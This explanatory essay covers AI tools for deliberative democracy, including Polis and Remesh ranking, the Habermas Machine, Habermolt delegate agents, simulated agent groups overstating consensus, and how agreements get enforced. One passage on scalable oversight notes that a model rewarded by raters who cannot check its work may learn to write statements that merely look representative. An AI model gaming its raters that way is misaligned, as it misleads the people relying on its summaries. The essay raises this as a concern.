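James Fishkin, the Stanford professor who introduced deliberative polling, describes the obstacle as a trilemma among three democratic goals. Participation means that as many people as possible take part. Political equality means that everyone's view counts the same. Deliberation means that people consider the issue carefully before they decide. Familiar procedures tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third:

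| Procedure | Participation | Equality | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National vote | High | High | Low |
| Open online forum | High | Low, because organized groups can dominate | Possible |
| Deliberative poll of a random sample | Low | High | High |

AI might ease the trilemma because a language model can process 1,000 written opinions at once. According to Tessler and colleagues, the amount of text that leading models can process grew about 1,000-fold between 2022 and 2025. But deliberation still takes a lot of participants' time, and they have no more of it than before.

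Deliberation doesn't always need to involve large numbers of people. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, points out that the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its own size, not the size of the population. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether it represents a city of 500,000 or a country of 60 million. A government that only wants to know what the public would think after careful discussion therefore doesn't need to hear from millions. The argument for involving more people is that a sample leaves out nearly everyone affected by the decision.

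### How Polis and Remesh find support across groups

Polis, which the 2020 agenda mentioned, and the similar platform Remesh reached large groups before language models could write usable statements. Participants on these platforms vote on short statements instead of talking. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that this loses some of the richness of conversation but lets more people take part.

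Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyses 119 Polis conversations and describes how they work:

1. The organizer writes some opening statements, typically about 23.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to it, but they can submit a statement of their own, of up to 140 characters, for others to vote on.
3. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into between two and five groups.
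4. It ranks the statements by their support across these groups.

The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and people cast about 32 votes each. In the largest, more than 33,000 supporters of a German political movement voted on what the movement should stand for.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the ranking. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

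(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of early votes from producing an extreme estimate. Suppose that 100 people form two groups, of 70 and 30, and all of them vote on three statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 70 | Agree, group of 30 | Agree overall | Polis score | Lowest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
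| A | 63 | 3 | 66 | 0.11 | 10% |
| B | 44 | 19 | 63 | 0.39 | 63% |
| C | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.42 | 43% |

Statement A has the most votes overall, but Polis ranks it last because almost everyone in the smaller group rejects it. The ranking therefore gives a small but united group something close to a veto.

Remesh ranks statements by the last column, the approval rate in the least favourable group, and would put B first. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two platforms can disagree. For a given total number of supporters, the Polis score is highest when each group supplies the same number, whereas the Remesh score is highest when each group approves at the same rate. So Polis can favour statement C, which fewer than half of the larger group support.

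On Remesh, organizers usually define the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians. Participants write opinions and vote on some of those written by others, and the software predicts how they would vote on the rest. In the version that Revel and Pénigaud describe, a language model then condenses the statements with the broadest support, experts review the result, and participants vote again.

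A statement can rank high without much support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who vote along party lines, except for one Republican and one Democrat who agree on a couple of issues. A statement that only those two support has 1% approval in each party, which is enough to rank it above a statement with 100% approval in one party and none in the other.

The ranking also depends on how the software groups people. Polis reported only two groups in 75% of the conversations for which Gelauff had the number of groups. When Gelauff recalculated that number from the final votes, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations. One reason is that Polis builds each new grouping on the last, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. Neither the reported nor the recalculated number is necessarily right. Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division,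 since a statement that unites a town's drivers and cyclists may still divide its owners and renters. To score a statement, their alternative uses every other statement in turn to divide people, measures support on both sides, and averages the results.

Polis also influences which statements people see, using a formula that favours statements others have agreed with. If ten people have voted on each of two statements, one that all ten support gets 121 times the priority of one that all ten oppose, other things being equal. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff found that 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, but it isn't clear how much the formula contributed to that. Comparing conversations from before the bug with those during it could help clarify this.

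### What language models add

Polis produces a map and a ranked list, which someone still has to interpret. Language models can summarize the results, predict missing votes and write statements that no participant submitted.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries can leave out self-described minorities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites the same study as evidence that summaries depend on the order in which a model reads the opinions, but the study found no meaningful effect of order.

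Predicted votes can make a divided group look more united. Remesh's predictions are reportedly 75–80% accurate. Suppose that a model predicts every vote, gets 80% of them right, and is equally likely to be wrong about supporters and opponents. If 10% of a group supports a statement, the model will predict

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%.

If 90% of the other group supports the statement, the model will predict 74% support. Statement A in the table would still lose to B, but its lowest approval rate would look more than double its true value. The model's real errors may follow a different pattern, and Remesh also has actual votes.

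Errors may also affect some people more than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that models predicting individuals' political choices were more accurate for people who described themselves as younger, liberal and college-educated. If such models voted on people's behalf, they would cast votes the person wouldn't have cast more often for older conservatives than for younger liberals.

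### Merging 1,000 people in stages

Tessler and colleagues propose hierarchical aggregation to avoid bland statements in large groups. This method finds agreement within small groups and then among the groups. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the Habermas Machine writes a statement for each table. It then sorts the tables into ten clusters of ten, writes a statement for each cluster from its tables' statements, and writes a final statement from the ten cluster statements. The machine produces 111 statements in all, and each combines only ten texts.

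Combining group statements in stages can erase a widely held view. Suppose 1,000 residents sit at 100 tables of ten, and at each table three people want to keep a bus route that the other seven would close. If each table's statement follows its majority, none of the 100 statements supports the bus route, and the minority's view doesn't reach the later stages. A simple vote of all 1,000 would have shown that 30% wanted to keep the route.

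The seating can matter more than the numbers. If the majority decides at every stage, these are possible results:

| Supporters of the bus route | Where they sit | Tables won | Clusters won | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Three at every table | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 | Close it |
| 400 | Four at every table | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 | Close it |
| 216 | Six at each of 36 tables, with six of these tables in each of six clusters | 36 of 100 | 6 of 10 | Keep it |

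The last arrangement would almost never arise by chance. With random seating, 300 supporters would have a majority at only about five tables and would probably win no clusters. But an organizer who assigned the seats could determine the result, much as politicians can by drawing electoral districts.

The Habermas Machine would probably do better than pure majority rule. In the 2024 experiments, its revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than proportional weight, so many tables' statements might include the bus route as a concern. If all ten statements in a cluster include it, the machine is unlikely to omit it. Smaller minorities are more likely to be left out. Thirty wheelchair users at 30 different tables would each be one of ten people at their table, and their concerns could appear in only about three of the ten statements in a cluster. Passing several statements up from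 each table, as with the representative slates described earlier, could preserve more of these views.

Tessler and colleagues present the method as a proposal that needs testing, and as of early December 2026 no published experiment with people appears to have tested it. The tables would be twice the size of the usual groups in the 2024 experiments, and the designers would have to decide whose votes count at the later stages. The reward model predicts how an individual will rank statements, not how a table will.

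### Checking a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions

Five people can read one another's opinions in a few minutes and judge whether a group statement is fair. If 1,000 people write 60 words each, reading everything takes about four hours. Tessler and colleagues call this a problem of scalable oversight, a term from AI safety for supervising AI on work that people can't easily check themselves.

Invented claims and omissions need different checks. If a statement says that many residents worry about noise, a checker can look for the opinions that mention noise. To find what the statement left out, the checker has to know what everyone wrote. Each resident can look for their own view but can't tell whether the statement describes the other 999 people accurately.

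Reading a random sample of opinions helps catch the larger omissions. If 30 of the 1,000 residents hold a view, someone who reads 100 opinions has about a 96% chance of seeing it. If only five hold it, the chance falls to 41%.

The difficulty also affects training, because if developers reward a model for high ratings from people who can't check its work, it may learn to write statements that merely look representative. Tessler and colleagues suggest having other AI systems criticize these statements, and cite an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. But those systems may miss the same views as the model that wrote the statement.

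They also suggest breaking the task into parts that people can check, which is another argument for hierarchical aggregation. The ten people at a table can compare the table's statement with their own opinions, and anyone can compare a cluster's statement with the ten below it. If enough people check their part, nobody has to read all 1,000 opinions. These checks would show where the bus route was dropped, but they wouldn't restore it.

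### From AI mediator to AI representative

All these methods still need people to write, read and vote. On Habermolt, a platform discussed earlier, AI agents take part in their users' place. In May 2026, Low and colleagues reported 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions on the platform, or about 15 opinions per agent.

An agent first interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, a text document that it uses in every deliberation. In autonomous mode, it regularly checks the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion without consulting the user. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.

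Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using text embeddings. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and lower scores mean more variety:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
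| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests that the models partly filled gaps in their information about their users with the answer they usually give to the question.

The evidence is indirect. Users who complete an interview may have more unusual views than those who don't, and there were only 33 interview-based opinions. An agent could also write a distinctive opinion that its user rejects, and the researchers didn't ask users whether the opinions were accurate.

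Users keep formal control over almost everything. They can set how often their agent joins new deliberations, edit its memory, opinions, rankings and candidate statements, and withdraw an opinion. A weekly email shows them the action that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. But that model compares the action with the agent's memory, so it could miss a mistake in the memory itself.

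Few users exercised this control. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may never have looked at them. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future opinions. The user has to find and fix the old ones individually, which takes more work the more the agent has done.

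Delegation therefore eases the trilemma mainly by changing what participation means. More people have an opinion on record, but most of them haven't considered the question or heard anyone else's reasons. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's views as well as combine them, and that absent users may miss that change. They leave open whether reading the results could have a similar effect.

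### Simulated groups that agree too much

Low and colleagues cite a stricter standard for AI representatives from earlier research: the group should reach the same outcome it would have reached if the people represented had taken part themselves. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports a test of this kind from September 2026.

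The task was the Wason card selection puzzle. Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and you must decide which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose 4 instead of 7.

Shao used a public collection of 500 groups that had discussed the puzzle by text chat. The researcher set up the simulation with 400 of them and held back the other 100 for the test. For each person in those 100 groups, Shao created an agent that started from the person's answer before the discussion. The agents then held their own discussion without seeing what the people had said. They ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and step-by-step reasoning. A group reached full consensus if all its final answers were identical, whether right or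 wrong:

| Groups compared | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| The 45 in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while agents almost always did. The scoring kept these silent people's last recorded answers, which could break a consensus among everyone else. In the 45 groups where everyone took part, the gap was 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second comparison, using the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps.

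Agreement among the agents was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still reached full consensus, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, much of the agreement came from the discussion. Only 31% of groups gave identical answers when the agents couldn't see one another's messages, compared with 87% when they could.

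Telling agents to stay in role reduced consensus in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their starting answer at every turn didn't reduce it further. This is discouraging for systems that rely on an agent's memory to keep it faithful to its user, although Habermolt's agents write and rank statements rather than talk to one another.

A puzzle with a correct answer is a limited guide to political opinion. Agents may converge on the answer because the model recognizes it or follows the same line of reasoning each time, and neither has to happen when people disagree about what matters. Shao also simulated five classroom groups in Japan, 20 people in total, that had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. These agents erred in the opposite direction, keeping to their initial opinions more than the people did. The sample is far too small to show that agents generally agree too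 little about politics. But the result does mean that researchers can't correct the consensus AI representatives report on a political question by subtracting the gap found in the card puzzle.

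## From agreed statements to decisions that are kept

Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can sincerely endorse the statement "we should cooperate" and still defect when they have to choose. Understanding and communication help people agree on a statement, but keeping an agreement depends on the 2020 agenda's other two capabilities, commitment and institutions. Habermas (1998), after whom Google DeepMind named its machine, saw a similar gap in moral argument. He wrote that "there is no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action," because people who have worked out together what is right may still lack a strong motive to do it.

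### What holds people to their word

Suppose that an AI mediator helps the builder and the homeowner with the half-finished kitchen to agree on a completion date. A week later, another customer offers the builder an extra £800 to start a different job at once. If the builder has left a deposit of more than £800 with a third party, who will give it to the homeowner if the kitchen is late, the builder does better by finishing the kitchen. If there is only a 50% chance that the third party would pay out, the deposit has to be more than £1,600. In general, a penalty F that follows a breach with probability q outweighs a gain G from breaking the agreement only if

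q × F > G.

An AI mediator can suggest the deposit and write the clause, but someone else still has to hold the money and decide whether the work was late. Precise wording makes the penalty more likely, because "the builder will finish by 30 June" is easier to enforce than "the builder will make every effort". The vague wording that helps a statement win approval therefore weakens it as a commitment.

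In private disputes, such people usually exist. The parties can sign a settlement as a contract and go to court over a breach. An online marketplace can refund a buyer or suspend a seller itself, without relying on either to comply. By 2014, eBay was handling more than 90% of its 60 million annual disputes without human intervention, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable*. The article lists enforcing outcomes and issuing binding evaluations among the possible future uses of AI in dispute resolution.

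Systems for public deliberation have far fewer ways to secure commitments. Reputation is often the easiest commitment device to use, but the Habermas Machine gives it up to encourage candour. Participants write and vote privately, so nobody can hold them to a statement that nobody knows they endorsed. Revel and Pénigaud identify a related weakness. Members of a citizens' assembly may meet over as long as nine months, form bonds, and claim responsibility for their proposals as a group. People whose opinions a model has combined never become such a group, so no collective body can make a promise.

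Participants often couldn't carry out the statement themselves. Five people who agree that voting should be compulsory haven't promised to do anything, and only a legislature can act on their view. What happens next depends on whether a public body has both the authority and a reason to act. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have attached a contract, deposit or penalty to an AI-written group statement and then checked whether people kept to it.

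### Uses outside the laboratory

From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote joint statements through a process that combined language models, online dialogues and a ranking that favours statements with support across groups. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran the process with the Alliance for Middle East Peace and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). The participants included Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the statements, which included joint demands to world leaders.

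That is a high level of agreement for people on opposite sides of a war, but peacebuilders already work towards an understanding with the other side, so the figure can't be generalised to all Israelis and Palestinians. The participants also demanded action from third parties, which is easier to agree on than a concession by one side to the other, and they had no authority over the leaders they addressed. The case is good evidence that, outside a laboratory, AI-assisted dialogue can produce text that both sides accept, but the 84% measures endorsement, not policy change.

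Taiwan's vTaiwan process had a closer link to government. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes how vTaiwan used Polis to map opinion groups and find points of consensus. In its best-known case, civic volunteers and officials used Polis in 2015 to ask people how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The following year, the government changed its rules so that licensed taxis could take bookings through apps. The ministries had the power to write the rules, and the process gave them conditions that otherwise divided groups supported.

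Even so, the process did not settle matters with Uber, which suspended its service in Taiwan for about two months in early 2017 after the government raised fines for unlicensed operation. The consultation's effect is also hard to judge, because Taiwan would have had to respond to Uber in some way without it. Participants wrote the statements themselves, so the case supports connecting an opinion-mapping tool to a ministry but is not evidence about AI mediators that write proposals.

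A more recent government use of AI is a tool for Singapore's small claims. The tribunal can decide a case if the parties don't settle, which gives them a reason to settle and to keep to the result. The tool only summarizes the issues and evidence, so the commitment comes entirely from the tribunal.

People can also be satisfied with a process that changes nothing. In surveys after the Habermas Machine experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, which was a written statement, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. A city that judged its consultation by such a survey could count it a success even if the council never read the statement.

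### Why good recommendations go nowhere

Deliberation run without AI often fails to change policy. *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) looks back on more than three decades of civic assemblies, participatory budgeting and similar processes. Technically excellent processes often produced thoughtful recommendations that had no effect, while more modest ones sometimes changed policy for reasons unrelated to their quality. If this is right, a better-written group statement will often make little difference to what a government does.

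One of the more consistent findings is that recommendations have tended to get further when officials promised beforehand to put them to a vote or to respond publicly by a certain date. Such a promise is a soft commitment device, because breaking it embarrasses the official. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the promise, since officials who make one may already want to act. Leighninger adds that some processes without a formal promise have still shifted debates or built lasting coalitions.

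Officials also answer to the whole electorate, not only to the people who took part. Leighninger therefore argues that a process often needs a critical mass of residents who attend meetings, answer surveys or at least follow the news about it. Reaching that critical mass is a better reason to use AI to involve thousands of people than getting a larger sample. If 20,000 residents have written opinions about a bus route, many of them will notice what the council does next. Agents that deliberate in their users' absence, as on Habermolt, would put much less pressure on officials, because a user who never looked at the opinion has little reason to be angry when officials ignore it.

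Developers claim speed as one of the main benefits of AI mediation. The Habermas Machine's designers illustrate the need for it with a US consultation on how to allocate kidneys for transplant. Patients, experts and advocates helped produce a new ten-variable formula, and the designers say the process's only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. But deliberation may not be the slow part. Leighninger points out that people can decide together what they think after a few months of organizing and a few days of discussion, while policymaking takes months or years more. By the final vote, the public's interest may have faded. Cutting the discussion from days to minutes would leave most of that delay in place.

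Making deliberation a regular part of government helps with several of these problems. In the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure before the public votes on it. Voters who merely knew about the panels' work showed measurable changes in their sense of political efficacy. In Chicago's 49th Ward, residents regularly help decide how to spend public money. Both programs run on a fixed schedule, and participants know which decision their work feeds into.

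Research on AI tools for deliberation tends to stop before an institution acts on what people agreed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* divides online deliberation into four stages: gathering views, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis. Participants decide on the conclusions themselves, but none of the stages covers what an institution does with those conclusions. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a framework for governing AI in cities, sets a stricter standard by treating a procedure as valid only if it can change an institutional decision. The framework has not yet been through a full municipal cycle of buying a system, using it, handling complaints and retiring it.

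Leighninger advises organizers to consider what businesses, community groups and citizens could do themselves, as well as what governments could do. If neighbours agree on a rota for walking children to school, they don't need the government to carry it out, and they will soon notice if someone doesn't turn up. Agreements reached with an AI mediator's help might be easiest to keep in such cases, provided the participants know who has agreed to what.

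### Whether consensus is the right aim

Some critics would not want these systems to produce consensus even if governments acted on it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but warns that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and whether it is morally inclusive. Volpe connects these problems to practical autonomy, people's capacity to decide for themselves how to act.

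Palomo Hernández argues that the designers of the Habermas Machine misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith have to be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose a position. That doesn't mean the argument should end in agreement, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". In a roughly similar way, jurors should listen as though they might be persuaded, but a hung jury hasn't necessarily deliberated badly. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine's design doesn't allow deliberation to end without an explicit agreement.

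The objection is partly right. The machine always returns a winning statement, and its reward model favours whatever people are likely to endorse. But participants can rate that statement low, and the researchers recorded how much disagreement remained. In the session on compulsory voting, one of the five people still disagreed at the end. The further objection that the machine is designed to maximise total satisfaction applies more to the 2022 predecessor than to the later version, which replaced adding up scores with an election.

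Evidence from ordinary deliberation supports the view that consensus is unusual. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) measures the average distance between people's survey answers before and after they deliberate. Human groups began about 18.8 points apart and moved 1.21 points closer, so about 94% of the distance remained. Designers who judge a system by how much disagreement it removes are aiming for something that discussion seldom achieves.

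Zaghouani summarizes a more political objection from Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that treating democracy's difficulties as technical problems depoliticizes them and cuts out intermediaries. They would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements than gather opinions from isolated individuals. Their argument also applies to commitment, since five tenants who endorse a statement about repairs have little power over their landlord, but a tenants' association can organize a rent strike. AI consultations that drew people away from such organizations might produce more agreement but leave people with less power to see it carried out.

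Whether they would do so is an open question. Organizations could also use the same tools. The machine's designers suggest that it could help a party write its platform or a neighbourhood association settle its rules. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* partly develops the first idea. In its design, AI agents built from institutional records represent a party's lawmakers, and a mediating model combines the agents' positions into a statement on a bill over several rounds. The lawmakers still have the authority, though, and an agreement among the agents doesn't commit them to vote for anything.

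A third objection is that people lose something when they don't meet. In Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. Sætra thinks much of the democratic work happens through the friction such a system removes, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people see what others value. At the Burnes Center's 2025 event, José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people reach agreement through argument or only refines what they already share. According to The GovLab, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested hybrids that keep elements of traditional discussion. That concedes much of the objection but leaves the machine a useful role in drafting text for people who also meet.

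### Reporting disagreement as a result

The designers' main reply is that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. A group can endorse a fair account of where it disagrees, and if the process was fair, its members may accept an outcome they dislike. In the dispute about the bus route, a statement might read: "We disagree about closing the route. We agree that the decision depends on how many people would lose their only way to reach the hospital." Both sides could sign this without giving up anything, and the council would know what to find out before it votes. But the statement could be an evasion if the group could have found a compromise, such as keeping the route on weekdays. An accurate record of disagreement therefore meets the agenda's aim of understanding, but it creates a joint gain only if someone uses it to reach a better decision.

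Some newer designs include disagreement in the output. Zaghouani would require every statement to have a "tension" line that names unresolved conflicts between values. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that hold different positions and exchange arguments without a central controller. The agents either reach a shared position or produce an explicit account of what still divides them, and a person makes the decision.

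*EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes over the environmental effects of data centers. Two AI personas receive the same evidence, the second responds to the first, and the system puts the exchange in a table. Its developers argue that disagreement over values is part of the record in such disputes, and they test whether the exchange keeps that disagreement visible. A resident could use the table to see whether two positions rest on different facts or different priorities.

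These systems depend on agents that differ from one another. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, groups of language models began only about 6.5 points apart, roughly a third of the human figure, and were about as far apart or slightly further apart after discussion. Human groups were still about 17.6 points apart after deliberating. If agents this similar report that no conflict remains, they may never have represented the conflict at all. People's own opinions are a safer starting point for a record of disagreement, even if a model writes the record.

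### Who controls the mediator

Whoever picks the question can shape the answer. Palomo Hernández points out that the researchers' example questions for the 2022 system included whether horoscopes are good for people to read, but nothing about regulating large technology companies. One was whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which may suggest that these taxes have already risen a lot. The researchers also removed questions they considered unsuitable, but didn't publish what they counted as extremist or offensive. Palomo Hernández contrasts this control over the questions with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that members of a democracy should control its agenda.

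This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, and a town using the machine could choose its own questions. Human-led assemblies have the same weakness. Revel and Pénigaud note that sponsors and organizing committees choose the experts, set the priorities and control the pace, and that citizens' assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. But a company that supplied one mediator to many towns would have a kind of influence that no single committee has. Google also has an interest in how the public sees AI, and Palomo Hernández suggests that research on a socially useful application serves partly as marketing.

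The rule that selects a statement is harder for participants to notice than the question. Zaghouani proposes scoring each draft by

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

Coverage measures how well a draft reflects all the clusters of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important critiques. The four weights add up to 1. Suppose that two drafts have these scores:

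| Draft | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure | Total if only endorsement counts | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A wins if only endorsement counts, and B wins if the weights are equal. Anyone who could adjust the weights after seeing the drafts could pick the winner while appearing to apply a neutral formula. Zaghouani therefore wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on a range for each weight beforehand and sign a record of it, which would commit the organizers as well as the participants.

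Participants also need a way to object to the text. In the same proposal, each person can challenge up to three clauses per round as misrepresenting what they wrote. Members of under-represented clusters get more challenges, according to the formula 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the cluster's share of representation. With a share of 0.5, a person would get four. People could ask which clauses their contribution influenced, or which contributions a clause came from. They would also have to ratify the final statement and could veto it. These steps give participants more control but take up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

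A city that buys an AI mediator needs its own powers over the supplier. *The urban right to AI* lists public disclosure of what each system may decide, a way to complain and get a review, and a scheduled decision on whether to keep using the system. A fuller version adds a contractual right to audit a system and groups of residents who can pause it. Small budgets, review bodies that lack independence and suppliers' intellectual property claims can each weaken these powers, and a city can follow every procedure without changing anything. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democratic ends.

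Revel and Pénigaud call it a dangerous misuse to make a language model's output binding, even though that would be one way to guarantee that an agreement leads to action. In an ordinary vote, everyone can see that each person counts once, but people can't check that a language model treated their contributions equally, and they can't hold it morally responsible for the result. The model can also produce a plausible justification for almost any outcome. Revel and Pénigaud would use its output to help people find a direction, and leave decisions to institutions that answer to citizens.

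Making the agreed statements binding would also give participants a reason to exaggerate and companies a reason to bias the model. The Habermas Machine's results come from a setting without those pressures, so they can't show that giving it more power would be safe.

### Whether people accept AI in this role

People seem more interested in deliberating than politicians often assume. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites research from 2010 which found that many people were willing to deliberate, and that dissatisfaction with conventional politics drew them to it. But the German study discussed in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found that people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

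People who have used such systems are more positive. Besides their own surveys, the machine's designers cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures. This evidence is compatible with the German responses, which were about the idea of such systems rather than the experience of using one. The users had also agreed to take part, and the people most opposed to AI, who matter as much to a public consultation as those who enjoy it, may never have signed up.

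High approval can also reflect too much trust. Participants found the machine's statements less biased than those of human mediators, and Sætra warns in Communications of the ACM that people may examine a text less critically if they believe its author is neutral. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same statements, telling one group that a person wrote them and the other that an AI did. If the AI label raised ratings, part of the machine's appeal would come from its reputation.

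People who don't get what they want are the hardest to persuade to accept a decision. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats dissent as useful information and links a model's predictions to interviews that people can inspect, so that those who lose can see what the other side experienced and whether the system took account of their reasons. The study looks at whether people feel heard and trust the outcome. A harder test would be whether residents who opposed closing the bus route accept the decision or go to court once the council closes it.
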